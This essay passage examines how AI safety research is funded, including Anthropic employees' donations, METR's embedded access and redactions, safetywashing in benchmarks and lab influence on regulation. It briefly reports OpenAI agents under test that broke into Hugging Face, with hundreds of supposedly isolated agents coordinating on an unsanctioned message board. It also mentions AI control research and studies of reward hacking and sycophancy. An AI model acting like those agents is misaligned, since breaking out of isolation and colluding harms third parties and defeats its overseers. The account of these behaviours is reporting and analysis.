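The critics also point out that the donors' wealth rises and falls with the value of a lab. This is true while the donors hold shares, but becomes less true as they sell them and buy other things. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The Public Benefit Fund depends even more heavily on the company's success. If Anthropic's value rose 50% above the baseline and the board added the extra 2%, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% of the company and more than double in value.

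This matters only if a recommendation to stop building more powerful models would threaten that wealth. It usually would, because investors pay for the profits they expect from future models. But a limit on all labs might hurt a leading lab less than its rivals. Some potential donors also want a slower pace. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

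Donors also tend to support work they find sensible, and people who chose to work at a lab probably don't think labs should shut down. Even if they all give sincerely, their donations could make groups that test models or advise labs much richer than groups that campaign for a halt. This would be industrial selection with thousands of private donors in place of one company. A director who sees the pattern might also soften a report to avoid losing support, even if nobody asks for it.

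There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder could also turn down a protest group because it thinks protests don't work, or because it disagrees with the group's aim. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly for only about two weeks, so most of the argument is still a prediction about money not yet given.

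Some employees reject the idea that their shares affect their judgement. One at Anthropic, who has pledged half of their equity to charity, argues that friends, colleagues and a stable, prestigious job bias them far more than the share price does. This may be true, but those social pressures probably bias them in the same direction as the money, and the reply doesn't address the selection argument.

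Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said that Coefficient has no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it works on many of the same issues as the OpenAI Foundation. He is right about Coefficient's money so far, which came mostly from Facebook. That may change, because Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come, because the donors are separate individuals.

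In *AI safety and security need more funders*, Coefficient also asks new funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Transformer points out that this will only work if Anthropic's employees make their own grant decisions. If they hand their money to Coefficient, the field will have more donors, but the same people will choose the grants.

Berger's best defence is that without philanthropic funding there might have been no outside scrutiny. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate, and Berger said this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and he doesn't want companies to regulate themselves.

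The Next Web raises a different concern, that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for examining AI just when the case for examining it grew stronger. This concern is reasonable for future funding but applies less to Coefficient's present budget. Donors could reduce the risk by selling their lab shares early and investing elsewhere, which would also weaken their financial interest in the labs.

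### Who refuses the money?

Safety groups have very different rules on industry money. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control, takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading labs. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI capabilities, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer compared them in early 2026.

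A group with no published rule on lab money doesn't necessarily take it. MIRI is unlikely to be offered much anyway, because its views are unwelcome to the labs. FAR.AI, however, has taken money that came partly from labs, through a grant from the AI Safety Fund.

METR's rule is the strictest of these, but it may have a gap. METR receives grants from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, and Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gave to such a pool without naming a recipient, some of the money could reach METR even though the employee hadn't directed it there. METR could close this gap by asking pooled funds to keep lab employees' donations separate.

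Refusing money can also make it harder for a group to hire. METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, a tiny sum for a lab (METR, 2025). Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, says that METR has to compete with AI labs for researchers and that the labs' pay limits its hiring. She also says that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

### Access as a form of payment

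An evaluator that takes no lab money still needs access to the lab's models. METR uses a significant amount of free model time from AI companies for evaluations and its own research and engineering. It also needs a lab's permission to assess unreleased systems or safety practices. The lab can withdraw both the free model time and the permission, so access can create some of the same dependence as a grant. Academics who studied Meta's platforms faced a similar problem when the company controlled their data.

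Labs have recently allowed outsiders to see much more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose their private information. It said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

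In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have. They now work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The company also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. SecureBio has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helped finance, but one grant from a shared fund falls well short of financial dependence.

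METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much the power to redact can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each counted. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

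OpenAI has let outside testers try early versions of its models since GPT-4, and says it lets them use their own methods. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of risks such as deception, long-running autonomous work and cyberattacks, alongside the tests it ran under its own safety framework. Testing before release matters because a warning does much less good afterward.

The writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR's place inside Anthropic provides very little protection, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. The field is small. Redwood's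 chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and METR now lists him as a member of its staff.

Gyges's most important objection is that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes a report. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could say so publicly, and the company might lose trust. This gives METR some protection against losing access over a single harsh finding, but less against a gradual narrowing of what it can see, because each new restriction may look too minor to justify a public fight. A law guaranteeing evaluators' access would address this problem, which METR's refusal of lab money does not.

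## Does the AI safety agenda serve the companies that pay for it?

METR's refusal of lab money may protect its own findings, but it doesn't affect which questions other researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, a category that included bias and privacy. The companies concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend. Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version using the same sample in 2026.

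After splitting the credit for joint papers, only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI (4%) dealt with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The 1,527 include papers of every kind, not just safety papers. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), by the same team, therefore wrongly says that 96% of the companies' safety output stops at concerns from before release. The universities did only slightly better, at 6%. At that rate, the companies would have published about 93 papers on high-risk topics.

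The gap also varies by topic. Universities were nearly three times as likely as companies to write about misinformation, but companies were twice as likely to write about hallucinations and other errors, which make a product harder to sell. In both groups, about 0.4% of papers covered persuasion, addiction or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where a company might have the most to hide. These counts are rough, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for a few words. For example, a paper counted as medical if it mentioned clinicians or hospitals, but not if it mentioned only patients.

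Company staff wrote or co-wrote all of the company papers, so the study can't show how lab money affects outside researchers. Specialisation might also explain some of the gap. Labs have unreleased models to test, while hospitals and universities are better placed to study patients and students. But this explanation is weak for questions that need records of how people use a product, since the companies hold those records and rarely share them.

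Cost is another possible explanation. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from doing research on people. Lack of time was the biggest barrier, followed by lack of funding and trouble finding participants. One researcher had to drop a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These costs would push researchers towards studying models even if no company wanted them to, though funders could change that by paying for more studies of people.

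In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at top AI conferences in 2025 were about harms to users' thinking or mental health. One of the five causes they suggest is industry's capture of academic research. Others include legal requirements and the difficulty of detecting such harms early.

An earlier survey found gaps within technical safety work. In 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mapped the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found no papers on AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developers. Redwood was already studying AI control with philanthropic money, so outside funding supported a topic the labs had neglected. But the survey missed many papers and covered only work done before release, so it can't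 confirm that companies neglect what happens afterwards.

### Two meanings of safetywashing

"Safetywashing" usually means that a company talks about safety to look responsible without changing what it does. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the word a testable, technical meaning by defining it as presenting a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in safety. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this criticism came from inside the safety field.

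They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that varies most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. If B is the table of scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

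Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank the same on both tests except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they called any correlation below 40% low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

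| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that unlock harmful answers | −31.4% |
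| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. Sometimes the result depended on the formula used to score a model, as it did for calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they gave a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A company could therefore train a more accurate model and report a better Brier score without improving the model's calibration.

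An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that knows more probably does repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits users. Ren and colleagues argue that this would have happened anyway as models improved, so developers shouldn't present it as the result of special work on safety. The correlations also can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of safety work, because the companies that can afford to train the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe.

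Later work supports the main finding but complicates it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to their rankings on ability tests than to one another. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently, perhaps because words like "bias" cover several things.

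The bias test BBQ shows how both meanings of safetywashing can apply to the same case. In one BBQ question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and a model could get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. For comparison, BBQ also includes questions that the passage does answer. Ren and colleagues found that scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result. In 2026, Desai and colleagues found that overall BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, and that it was often the only bias result companies reported with new models. So companies publish numbers that make progress in general capability look like progress on safety, though they may just be copying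 one another's reports.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. R-Judge's headline score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16 with the same test. That figure was 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models, so results from a few models can be very misleading. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents can be less safe.

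These studies don't show that industry money produced the bad benchmarks, because they didn't compare benchmarks made with company funding to benchmarks made without it. Academics can also build such a benchmark without a company asking for it. Dan Hendrycks, the last-named author of *Safetywashing*, was at a university when he led the team that built ETHICS. Ren and colleagues also blame researchers who describe work on general ability as safety research to win grants. If that is common, philanthropic money is adding to the problem, but they don't estimate how often it happens.

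### Distraction, or work that never slows a lab?

Ethics critics who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms often add that it makes the product sound impressive, because software that could end the world must be very powerful. Strauss and colleagues make part of this argument when they blame ideas about existential risk, along with commercial incentives, for the labs' focus on models in isolation. If they are right, this is a case of industrial distraction.

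The evidence that the AI safety agenda distracts from present harms is mixed. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that false information and discrimination were the leading topics in safety research at top AI conferences from 2022 to 2025, ahead of malicious uses such as cyberattacks. Those present harms still get a lot of attention. But Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't count papers on loss of control, so their figures can't show whether that subject grew at the expense of others.

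The labs did not invent the safety agenda. Strauss and colleagues trace it to work by Yudkowsky in 2002 and Bostrom in 2014, before OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Donors began supporting Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, in 2000. This history is good evidence that companies did not make up the danger to sell software, but it does little to answer the charge of industrial selection, since companies could have helped one part of an existing agenda grow much faster than the rest.

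The claim about flattery is harder to assess, because warnings of catastrophe might impress investors but might also frighten customers and invite regulation. Showing that companies gain from the warnings would require evidence of how people respond to them, not just a possible motive.

Safety critics make nearly the opposite complaint. They take the danger seriously and say that labs favour work that doesn't slow them down. Alignment is their best example, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues write that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability.

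OpenAI's 2023 grants give this complaint some support, since scalable oversight was one of their preferred topics. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two sets of questions often used in this research, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability. A researcher could therefore report progress on oversight when models had mostly become better at answering questions. But researchers can also use the same questions to study a real safety problem, which is whether a weak supervisor catches a stronger model's mistakes.

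Damaging findings are not rare, as they would be if labs controlled the field completely. Anthropic's own researchers have published work on sycophancy and on models that exploit flaws in their training goals. In August 2026, METR reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

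METR needs access from the labs, so its report is good evidence that working closely with a lab doesn't always stop an evaluator from reporting problems. It is weaker evidence about the influence of funding, because METR takes no money from AI companies. OpenAI could also hardly have hidden an attack on another company, and a harsh report on a problem that only the lab knew about would be a stronger test of independence. Critics of the safety agenda could add that a lab can respond to such findings by improving its monitoring and continuing to build more powerful models.

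The two complaints are compatible. A company might prefer technical research on future models both to research on the harms of its current products and to research on whether it should stop developing AI. If so, funding alignment research would serve its interests.

### Influence on regulation

Companies also have a stake in research because it can affect how governments regulate them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named academic capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. These are informed opinions and don't measure how much influence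 each channel has.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Trinity College Dublin, looked for signs of regulatory capture in news coverage. It listed 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The articles covered the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

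The number 249 depends on what journalists chose to report and on a very broad list, which includes companies' violations of copyright and labour law. Such violations can be serious without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their findings on rhetoric are more useful here. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies that want weaker rules thus seem to rely mostly on ordinary business arguments rather than talk of extinction.

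One of their examples does fit the ethics critics' argument. The EU drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI with industry's participation, and the code grew weaker over successive drafts until protections for human rights became optional. The final code still requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them. It therefore gives catastrophic risk more weight than human rights, though this doesn't show that companies' research funding was the reason.

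Some critics suspect that companies support safety rules because small competitors can't afford to comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. That history may be a poor guide to AI labs, some of which openly ask for regulation.

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked confidential bill that Anthropic, one of these labs, had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic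 said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The bill supports the view that critics of the safety agenda hold about what labs want, because a government would find it very hard to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent before anything had gone wrong. But safety advocates publicly criticised the bill despite Anthropic's money and closeness to their field, and the company agreed to change part of it.
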